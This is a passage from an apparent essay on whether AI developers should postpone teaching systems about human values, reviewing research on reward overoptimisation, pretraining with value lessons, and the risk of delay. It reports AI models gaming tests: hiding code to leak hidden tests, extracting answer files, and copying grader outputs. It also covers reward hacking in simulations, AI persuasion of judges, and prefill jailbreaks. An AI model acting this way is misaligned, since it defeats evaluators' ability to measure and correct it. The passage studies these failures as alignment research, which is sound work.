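The woman could also say that she likes trams. Speaking is behaviour too, so the learner still needs an assumption, in this case that people usually mean what they say. With that modest assumption, a capable learner could learn a great deal. For instance, it could read millions of accounts of regret and learn what people consider their own errors. The result therefore leaves some hope for value learning, but developers have to supply a starting assumption that no increase in the learner's ability would replace. A restricted phase does not supply it either, because nothing in metallurgy helps determine whether a person who says "I regret that" is right.

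### Knowing what people want and not caring

Even if developers get these assumptions right and the system learns very well what people want, it may not use that knowledge to help them. A swindler may understand a widow's hopes better than her children do, and the fraud works because of that understanding. Similarly, an AI system's knowledge of what people want is part of its model of the world, and its goals determine how it uses that knowledge.

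Some people argue that a system which took "make people happy" to mean "drug everyone" would be too stupid to be dangerous. The usual reply is that the system could know what its developers meant and still pursue a different goal that it learned in training.

Another suggestion is to give the system the goal of doing what its developers mean. This is a good goal, but developers have to turn it into training examples or a formal rule, and if these are slightly off, the system gets a slightly different goal. Later it may understand the intended goal better than they do and see where they went wrong, but it would have no reason to correct the error, because nothing is wrong by the standard of its present goal. An instruction to switch to better values later runs into Petersen's objection that the system would already need a standard for "better".

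Feedback from the world widens the gap. If a system has a false belief about steel, its bridges sag, and it can learn from the unexpected result. A system with the wrong goal, such as collecting approvals instead of serving people, sees no unexpected result, because it gets the approvals it predicted. Greater ability therefore tends to correct a system's beliefs without changing its goals.

Davis expected compliance to be the easy part once a machine understood morality. Recent tests of language models suggest that training has only partly achieved compliance.

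### How far a proxy can be trusted

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a system optimises hard for an imperfect model of what people want. They studied reward models, which are networks trained on people's comparisons of two answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the larger model's comparisons to serve as proxies.

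The simplest way to optimise for a proxy is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As n grows, the chosen answers become less typical of what the language model would ordinarily write. Gao and colleagues expressed the difference as a distance d, the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence, which for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward, measured from the average of unselected answers, followed the curve

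R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α describes the initial benefit of optimising and β how quickly the benefit wears off. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. Then it falls, to 1.6 again at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the selected answers are no better than unselected ones. Beyond that they are worse. The proxy's own score keeps rising throughout, so anyone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. These values of α and β are for illustration, but the shape is well supported for this method. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, where d is about 3.2. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with βd replaced by β log d.

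They suggest two main causes. One is noise, since selecting for a high score partly selects for lucky errors in the score. If noise of the simplest kind were the only cause, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. The fall comes mostly from the second cause, which is answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

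### A better judge or a better search

Both the reward model, which judges the answers, and the language model, which produces them, can become more capable. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models led to higher gold rewards, with β falling smoothly as size increased. This supports waiting, because a more capable model of people's judgements can withstand more optimisation. Larger reward models also generally improved faster than small ones as the data grew, but only once they had about 2,000 comparisons. Below that number, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. The researchers warned that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this threshold, so it may have been specific to their set-up.

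Enlarging the language model helped less. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model wrote better answers before optimisation and gained less from it, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance and it exploited the proxy about as much. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend. The researchers also cautioned that none of their models was powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that are.

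Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, kept the proxy reward fixed and made the systems optimising it more capable. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and a video game. They mostly varied network size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, more capable systems earned less of the true reward, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt.

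In one of the abrupt cases, a system controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road so that they no longer slowed the traffic. For example, ten cars on the motorway and one joining it might all travel at 25 metres per second after a merge. If the joining car stops instead, the other ten can travel at 30 metres per second and the average rises to 300 / 11 = 27.3, but the stopped car never completes its journey. Nothing in the results from smaller networks indicated that larger ones would do this.

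A flawed proxy doesn't always lead to failure. In the video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a pilot for surviving without shooting, though the true aim was to score points. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earned points. Whether added capability did harm depended on where the proxy and the true aim diverged, which designers often won't know in advance.

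Both studies are old and used small models, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of people's. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which fits the idea that stronger models represent subtler features.

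Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale and asked how much the amount of feedback matters. A reward model with 70 billion parameters played the part of people, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The team varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

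√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence (the square of Gao's d), and min takes the smaller of the two. If feedback is the limit, doubling the gain means multiplying log M by four, which takes a developer from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. If K is larger than log M, the extra optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. In the experiments, the predicted dependence on M fitted well at all three proxy sizes. It survived even when the team added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

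In the theory, the limit applies however cleverly a learner uses the comparisons. But the proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so judging one answer reveals nothing about the rest. This rules out generalising from one case to another, which is a capable learner's main advantage. The experiments are stronger evidence, because real networks do generalise and the gains still grew slowly. However, they only went up to 4 billion parameters, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human judges.

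Fresh feedback helps in principle. Gao and colleagues calculated that training a new proxy k times during reinforcement learning raises the final gold reward by βd log k. With β = 0.1, d = 5 and k = 4, that adds about 0.7. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, so each new proxy has to be as hard to exploit as the last. This becomes harder to guarantee as the system being trained grows more capable.

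### Passing the test without doing the task

Recent models are strong enough to look for flaws in their tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reported in June on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses such tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR considers it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids.

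METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that set out the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts. Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours), leaving them out gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement.

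OpenAI acknowledges instances of cheating in its own documentation for the model, as Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

The results are relevant to the gap between understanding and caring, because the task prohibited some of the methods used. But they aren't conclusive, since METR believes the wording of instructions also affects how often a model cheats. METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, because it might have learned to hide them.

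More capable models do not always cheat more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 somewhat older models on realistic office and programming tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. In one task, a model had to search a large log file for certain records. The honest way took about eight steps, but OpenAI's o3 found a file meant for the grading program and copied the answers in two steps. Overall, o3 completed 87.9% of its tasks and took improper shortcuts in 11.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% and took none.

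Thaman traces the difference mainly to how companies train their models after the initial stage. Two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training data took shortcuts at rates of 0.6% and 13.9%, and the second had learned mostly by reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the gap. The comparison still matters for a restricted phase, because a system that learns engineering by trial and error against automatic tests gets a lot of practice where shortcuts are rewarded.

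All 13 models took shortcuts more often when the tasks were harder. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 1.2%, a change too small to mean much by itself, and the rate for the second DeepSeek model rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. In multi-step tasks, the rate also jumped at the first step whose result the model couldn't check, and most questions about human values have answers a model can't check. Better-protected tests cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% while models succeeded honestly almost as often, so developers can do a lot to prevent shortcuts they anticipate. When models wrote out their reasoning, 72% of the episodes included an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient. A model that considers its shortcut legitimate has a different fault from one that knows it is cheating, and written reasoning may not reliably show which fault a model has.

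### Persuading the judge

Developers can prevent a system from tampering with a grading file, but someone still has to judge whether a value learner has understood people correctly, and a capable system may be able to change that person's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models persuade people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A comparison group discussed a neutral topic.

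The AI models shifted opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and stood to win bonuses. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the debaters still finished 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

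The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

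The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments measure its ability to persuade, not whether it would choose to. Its influence on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the charity experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. But an overseer who approves a system at the end of a conversation decides when the effect is strongest.

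During a transition, developers could limit a value learner to short, slow messages when it reports to its overseers, a simple precaution that removed the AI's whole advantage in this experiment. But if an AI can persuade people with many claims and no detailed model of the listener, a restricted system might influence its engineers the same way. Withholding human models would then protect people less than Kumar and Garrabrant hoped. The comparison is loose, though, because the AI models in these experiments had learned from human text. And if Garrabrant is right that overseers can't tell a system that serves people from one that manipulates them, they will have trouble noticing when a value learner begins to persuade instead of inform.

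### Where capability helps

Capability helps most with prediction. A stronger learner can consider more explanations of a person's behaviour, represent finer distinctions, and work out which question would be most useful to ask. If developers have told it truthfully what counts as evidence that someone wants something, it will probably learn more from that evidence than a weaker learner would. These advantages are larger for subtle wishes, such as those behind an old man's agreement to move, than for a preference between 19 and 21 degrees.

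Greater capability does not help developers choose the assumptions that separate what people want from their mistakes, and it does not make a system act on what it has learned. Whether the system is weak or strong, developers have to choose those assumptions before learning starts and use training to make the system act on what it learns. Failure does more harm with a strong system. A weak system with a wrong assumption misjudges the heating, while a strong one could redesign a city around the same error. Missing assumptions matter less if the system only has to learn what people want from one task than if it has to learn everything they value.

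For proxies, the effect depends on whether the judge or the optimiser is more capable. Gao's results favour a strong judge, and Pan's show the danger of optimising hard against a weak one. Both routes through a transition risk combining a weak judge with strong optimisation. In an upgrade, developers attach a new and barely tested model of human wants to a system that is already very good at searching for designs. In a new build, the value learner starts small beside powerful restricted systems, and if it directs them, they apply their full engineering ability to its early mistakes. Developers could reduce the mismatch by limiting how hard the restricted system optimises until the value model has learned from enough evidence. By Aouad's rule, 300,000 comparisons would justify a KL divergence of at most about 12.6, equivalent to choosing the best of about 800,000 answers. An alloy system that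 can search through billions of designs would exceed that limit in its ordinary work.

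## What training experiments show about teaching values early or late

A restricted system that is later upgraded would learn about human values after most of its training, while a value learner built from scratch could learn about them from the start. Researchers have tried small versions of this comparison on language models by teaching some models a lesson early in training and others a similar lesson late.

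Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In post-training, developers use a much smaller set of examples and ratings to turn it into an assistant. They usually leave values until this second stage, but they don't postpone human models.

### Feedback throughout or only at the end

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether post-training is too late to teach a model human preferences. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and used automatic scorers in place of human judges. One scorer rated how offensive a sentence was, another counted personal details such as email addresses, and a third counted violations of the style guide for Python code.

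"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compares ordinary pretraining with five methods that use scores for how well text matches human preferences. Filtering discards low-scoring documents. Conditional training keeps them but puts a marker before each sentence or line of code to show whether it scored well, and users later prompt the model with the "good" marker. Unlikelihood training makes the model less likely to produce low-scoring passages. The remaining two methods give more weight to passages or tokens that score well. Conditional training offered the best balance overall, cutting the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 with little loss of general ability. The model still trained on the offensive sentences, but as examples of what not to write.

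Korbak and colleagues then took ordinary models that had finished 50% or 90% of pretraining and used the scores only for the rest of pretraining. Late feedback always gave worse results. On personal details, the model that had feedback throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for one that had it only in the second half, and the gap was wider when feedback covered only the last tenth. The team also had another AI model write prompts to extract personal details. A model with feedback throughout took ten rounds of these prompts to reach the score that a model with late feedback reached after one.

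The late models' disadvantage could have causes other than timing, since they also received less feedback and had to unlearn habits they had picked up from the web. A restricted system trained on a subject like alloys would have no insults or home addresses to unlearn, so that part of the disadvantage might not apply to it.

### When safety lessons should start

Pratyush Maini and co-authors took the idea further in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They had a language model rewrite harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger. One instruction was to write a conversation in which a parent guides a child through a sensitive subject and explains why some ideas should be "understood rather than copied". They also turned the most harmful passages into requests paired with refusals, and scattered a warning token through harmful text.

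In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept these methods but varied when they started. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the safety material at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never, and the models read only safe text until then.

A delay often helped. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model that read only safe text was the least safe. Even harmless training can erode safety habits, so the team then trained the models further on school mathematics. The start at 20% held up best. When the models instead drafted several continuations at once and dropped those likely to lead to the warning token, starting at the beginning worked best.

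Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before safety lessons can become more than shallow rules. This is the most encouraging result here for postponing values. However, models that started safety lessons earlier also saw more safety material, so the experiment varied both amount and timing. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. The delay also excluded harmful text but not text about people.

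### The same comments, spread out or saved for last

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared teaching values early and late with the same amount of material. They wrote a constitution, a document that sets out the values they wanted. A language model then wrote first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging each document's content by the constitution. One model trained on these comments throughout pretraining, while another trained on the same comments only in midtraining, the final stretch of pretraining. Both then had identical post-training. The larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

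The model that saw the comments throughout followed the constitution better, especially on hard questions. It also did better on dilemmas that its training had never targeted. In one, an AI discovers that someone fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and it must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep getting the drug. Across the dilemmas, models that saw the comments throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest. Like models that had never seen the comments, the model taught late ranked learning and creativity highest, and it chose risky actions about as often as they did.

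The model given the comments only late in training resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model help with harmful requests) at least as well as the model given them throughout. Late training could therefore teach a model to refuse, but it hardly changed which values the model prioritized when they conflicted.

This is the best evidence so far that values taught late are learned less deeply. On risky choices, the advantage of teaching throughout was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger model. Two sizes are too few to establish that the gap grows with scale, and the team increased the parameters and the data together. None of the main versions saw the comments only at the beginning of training. The experiment compares spreading the comments throughout training with concentrating them at the end,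 so the benefit may have come from seeing them in many different contexts. If so, developers who upgrade a restricted system should spread lessons about values through all the material it reads about people, rather than save them for a short course afterwards.

Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when the style of post-training did not match the comments. Unless post-training connects the assistant to the character that the comments describe, the model can learn that character well and still answer as a different one.

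### Reading about good and bad AI

A model can also learn how to behave from descriptions of systems like itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a word list to filter out documents about AI, which removed 9.3% of the main training data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic data, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

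The team then asked each model 4,174 questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would spread. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates before post-training:

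| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. A restricted system would resemble the model trained without text about AI, but its training data would leave out even more, since it would include no examples of conduct, good or bad. These results suggest that leaving out such examples is better than training on the usual mix of good and bad ones, but much worse than deliberately adding good ones.

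Much of the effect survived post-training. When the instructions asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The timing of the examples made little difference. After post-training, a model that had read them throughout its training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. A model that had read them only in the last 1% of its training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, did so 15.2% of the time.

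That seems to conflict with Minder's results, but some of the difference may come from the tests. Tice's questions covered the same AI safety topics as the synthetic documents, while Minder's dilemmas were further from anything in the comments. Tice and colleagues also caution that two-option questions are simplistic and that their models were too weak for realistic tests.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports more realistic tests. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice's good or bad documents, then gave it reasoning training, in which a model practises mathematics, programming and similar problems. It left out safety training to make any effect of the documents easier to see. On Tice's questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In realistic conversations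 and in tasks where the model had to act, the good and bad documents led to broadly similar behaviour. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did better.

OpenAI has no good explanation for this. It suggests that stories of bad behaviour may make failures more salient to a model, and that earlier or larger doses might make the effect last longer. Practice on technical problems with checkable answers weakened the effect, which is worrying for a transition. A restricted system would do this kind of training most, and its owners would probably want it to continue after the upgrade.

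### A few examples to the contrary

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training can displace a motive that a model learned from documents. They invented a shipping business in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. The AI can either follow a charter, which assigns work according to qualifications and whose turn it is, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples of assignments. In these examples, the correct crew under the charter was also the cheapest, so the assignments fitted either motive.

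When the team later made the two motives conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The documents had determined which motive it learned from the ambiguous examples. But when the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The model could still recite the charter, and its answers still favoured following rules over making a profit. Its choices also became more sensitive to price, and it abandoned the charter more often as the fair crew became more expensive.

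Interviews with an upgraded system could therefore be badly misleading. Suppose developers teach the alloy system what its operators want and then put it back to work. If even a few of its tasks reward it for making a stronger alloy that the operators did not want, the old motive could return while the system still describes the new one correctly.

Descriptions were also a weak substitute for examples. In another run, the later examples all followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. The model learned those five fully. It followed the other two, which appeared only in the documents, 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. The benefit shrank when the team removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. This is a serious limit because developers want a value learner to act well in situations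 that nobody can demonstrate.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. When Baines and colleagues trained a smaller model with it instead of worked examples, and the model did not write out its reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points, down from 34. A version that did write out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

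These experiments used invented settings, and the team ran most of them only once. Baines and colleagues also expect that leading AI companies have better methods. The fragility they found also means that late teaching can work, since the 164 examples came late and changed the model's conduct a great deal. If the alloy system's old motive proved as fragile as the charter, developers could replace it quickly, but they would then have more trouble keeping the new motive in place than installing it.

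### Falling back to the larger lesson

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed elasticity as a general reason why the effects of later training wear off. Elasticity is a model's tendency to return to what it learned in pretraining when further training disturbs it. They measure how closely a model still fits a dataset by how much it can compress that dataset, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits.

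They compare the model to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the stiff spring stretches a little and the soft one a lot. In a model, the size of a dataset plays the part of stiffness:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKLᵢ

|Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ is how far the disturbance moves the model away from that dataset. F, the pull, is the same for every dataset. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the data about values, a small disturbance moves the model 1,000 times as far from the values as from the pretraining text.

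Ji and colleagues saved snapshots of each model at three points in its post-training. They trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones, and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower training error for all three models and all three datasets (0.159 against 0.202 in one case). This fits elasticity, although an earlier snapshot's answers might simply be easier to predict.

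Researchers also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster before levelling off. A similar experiment with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern. The effect grew as model size increased from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and as pretraining data increased from 2 to 3 trillion tokens.

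The formula for elasticity contains only the sizes of the datasets, not their order, although people often describe elasticity as a return to what a model learned first. Developers could therefore weaken it by making the later dataset large, and text about people is plentiful. A restricted system would still have been trained on a vast amount of technical material, and if it reverted, it would go back to doing engineering without considering people. It might only become less polite, which would be harmless, or it might pursue the alloy score again if its earlier training had given it that goal.

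The theory is far from settled, because it assumes a particular statistical distribution in the data and Ji and colleagues have not tested it across a complete course of training. It also fits poorly with the charter experiment, in which 164 examples had more effect than 190 million tokens of documents. However, those examples had the same form as the test, so the form of the training data may matter as much as the amount.

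### Safety in the first few words

Teaching values late can also fail if the training affects only the start of each answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and co-authors found that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of a response. The model learns to open with a refusal, but if an attacker supplies the opening words of a helpful reply instead, the model may go on to give the harmful answer. Qi and co-authors tried limiting changes to the opening tokens during later training, so that training on harmless material would be less likely to remove the refusals.

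Later work has tried to make safety training affect more of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models on safety examples in stages. By the study's measure, this suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as a standard method did. The improvement continued well into the response, with average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rising from 3.3 to 9.0.

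*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses an internal signal, already present in the model, that content is harmful. Chat systems place a marker before each of the assistant's turns, and inserting that marker partway through a harmful answer exposes the signal clearly. The signal grows stronger as the answer gets longer. So a model can be well into a harmful answer with this signal present, and its safety training has failed to connect the signal to what the model writes.

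Starting in pretraining may help as well. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), models learned to comment on the safety of what they read, either in post-training only or in both pretraining and post-training. Both groups kept the habit through harmless further training. When the researchers deliberately trained the models to misbehave, the group that had learned the habit only in post-training quickly lost it, while the other group kept it better. That group had also had more practice, so this comparison too can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

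### Networks that have learned for too long

Some abilities in animals develop properly only if the right experience comes early. In 2019, Alessandro Achille and co-authors reported something similar in neural networks that classify small photographs. They blurred the pictures for the first part of training and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the network never reached normal accuracy, even with much more training. When they turned the early pictures upside down instead, the network recovered almost completely.

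Blurring pictures removes the fine detail from which a network builds its basic features, while turning them upside down preserves edges and textures. A system trained on physics and engineering during a restricted phase would have rich data and plenty of features, so it might recover as the network trained on upside-down pictures did. But some features for understanding people, such as tracking what someone falsely believes, might have no counterpart in its earlier work. Experiments with photographs can't settle which possibility is closer to the truth.

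Shibhansh Dohare and co-authors (2024) studied loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. They trained one network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% on the 2,000th. They largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small share of the least-used units.

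A transition involves one big change of subject rather than 2,000 small ones, so it might do much less damage. The remedy is also a problem for an upgrade, because resetting parts of a powerful system could harm skills its owners rely on. A new build avoids the difficulty by starting with a fresh network.

### What the language models already had

Even the filtered models in these experiments were trained on novels, arguments and apologies from the start. Minder and colleagues build on the view that post-training assembles an assistant from the characters in such text. If that view is right, teaching values late mostly means selecting among those characters.

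Late training would have to teach a restricted system what a person is, that people want things, and to help people get what they want. This could make the training slower and its effects shallower than in any of these experiments. It could also make the new values cleaner, because the system would not have learned earlier models of liars or bullies that it could revert to. The experiments give reasons for both expectations but don't show which is right.

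### An experiment on the real case

Researchers could test this by training models on the same data in different orders, as Minder and colleagues did with their comments. About 80% of the data would be proofs, machine-generated programs and simulations of physical systems, with names and comments removed. Text about people would make up 19%, and lessons about values 1%.

A mixed model would train on the technical data, human text and value lessons together from the start. A late model would train on only the technical data first, then on the human text and value lessons together. A third model would follow today's order, with human text included from the start and value lessons added at the end. For comparison, a fresh network would train on only the human text and value lessons. All four would finish on the same short mixture, so that none had an advantage from having trained on the value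 lessons most recently.

The late model would need some practice in engineering before it was taught about people, or it would have no earlier goal to return to. The researchers could reward it for designing strong simulated beams. After the lessons about people, they could show it designs that would score well for strength but aren't what the client asked for, and count how often it followed the client's wishes instead of the score. They could then take all the models that can design beams, train them only on that task for a while, and repeat the count.

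The researchers should also record how many tokens of human text the late model needs to predict it as well as the fresh network does. If the late model needs more than the fresh network did, its technical training has made people harder to learn. To test whether this difficulty is specific to people, the researchers could also withhold a technical subject, such as the flow of liquids, and teach it equally late. If the late model were slow to learn both, the cause would be late learning in general.

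A model trained only on equations would have to learn English and psychology at the same time, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects. The researchers could first teach it simple English using program-generated sentences about beams and loads that never mention what anyone wants. The model would still pick up some information about people from the grammar, and the researchers could estimate how much by testing it on human text before the transition.

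A well-funded group could afford this experiment. Each of Tice's training runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so four of that size would take about 80,000. Smaller versions of all four would also be worth running, because the gap between early and late lessons in Minder's experiment was far larger in the bigger models. Models this small would have no reason to resist a change of goals and could not plan to, so the experiment would measure how well they learn a late lesson, and how long they retain it, when they are not resisting it.

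## Whether postponing lowers the total risk

A project that postpones human models runs two risks. Its restricted systems could cause a disaster before anyone teaches them about people, and if they don't, adding human models later still could. The plan makes sense only if these risks together are smaller than the risk of teaching values from the start.

### Two risks against one

Let s be the probability of disaster if developers teach AI systems values from the start. Let r be the probability that the restricted phase ends in disaster, and t the probability that the transition does, given that people have come through the restricted phase. The total risk of postponing is

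r + (1 − r)t

because the transition happens only if nothing has gone disastrously wrong before it. Postponing is safer when this total is less than s, which means

t < (s − r)/(1 − r)

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the numbers here are illustrations. Suppose s is 20%. Postponing then lowers the total risk only if t is below 15.8% when r is 5%, or below 11.1% when r is 10%. If r is 20% or more, postponing can't lower the total risk, even if the transition is perfectly safe.

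Postponing raises the total risk if the transition is exactly as risky as teaching values from the start. With s and t both at 20% and r at 5%, postponing gives a total risk of 24%, because people would run the 5% risk first and then still run the 20% risk.

The restricted phase carries risks other than accidents. The owners of restricted systems could misuse them, and other developers might not wait to add human models. A commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay argued that systems that know what people want will be more useful than systems that don't. On this view, leaving out human models makes sense only with very strong global coordination or if one project gets far ahead of the rest. Otherwise somebody else would probably build a powerful system with human models during the restricted phase, and the project that waited would have gained nothing.

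The formula also treats all disasters as equally bad. Suppose instead that failures on the early path and in the restricted phase cost half as much on average, because people can repair some of them. A failure in the transition costs the full amount, because by then the systems are powerful enough to leave nobody able to repair anything. Postponing is then better when

½r + (1 − r)t < ½s

With s at 20% and r at 5%, t now has to be below 7.9%. This quantifies the objection that postponing leaves more at stake. If a failed transition is twice as bad as the other failures, the limit on t is half what it would otherwise be.

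| s | r | Limit on t if all failures cost the same | Limit on t if a failed transition costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| 20% | 5% | 15.8% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2% | 3.1% | 1.5% |

Most of the difference between the rows comes from s. Someone who thinks that teaching values from the start fails half the time can accept a fairly dangerous transition, while someone who thinks it fails one time in twenty can accept almost none. Shah explained his disagreement with Garrabrant similarly in their 2021 conversation. He said Garrabrant was willing to take a long shot because he considered the other approaches pretty much doomed, while Shah preferred an approach that was likely to work and might halve the risk. Counting the need for a workable plan as well as the risk, Shah thought the usual route was more than a hundred times as likely to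 work.

Garrabrant said during the conversation that he was unsure whether working with or without human models was riskier, and he didn't claim that postponing them lowers the expected risk. He said the two risks differ in kind, since one comes from systems that learned to reason in an alien way and the other from systems that think about people in ways overseers can't check. He wanted researchers to study both approaches because neither satisfied him and the less familiar risk might turn out to be smaller than it looks.

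### A safer transition at the price of a riskier wait

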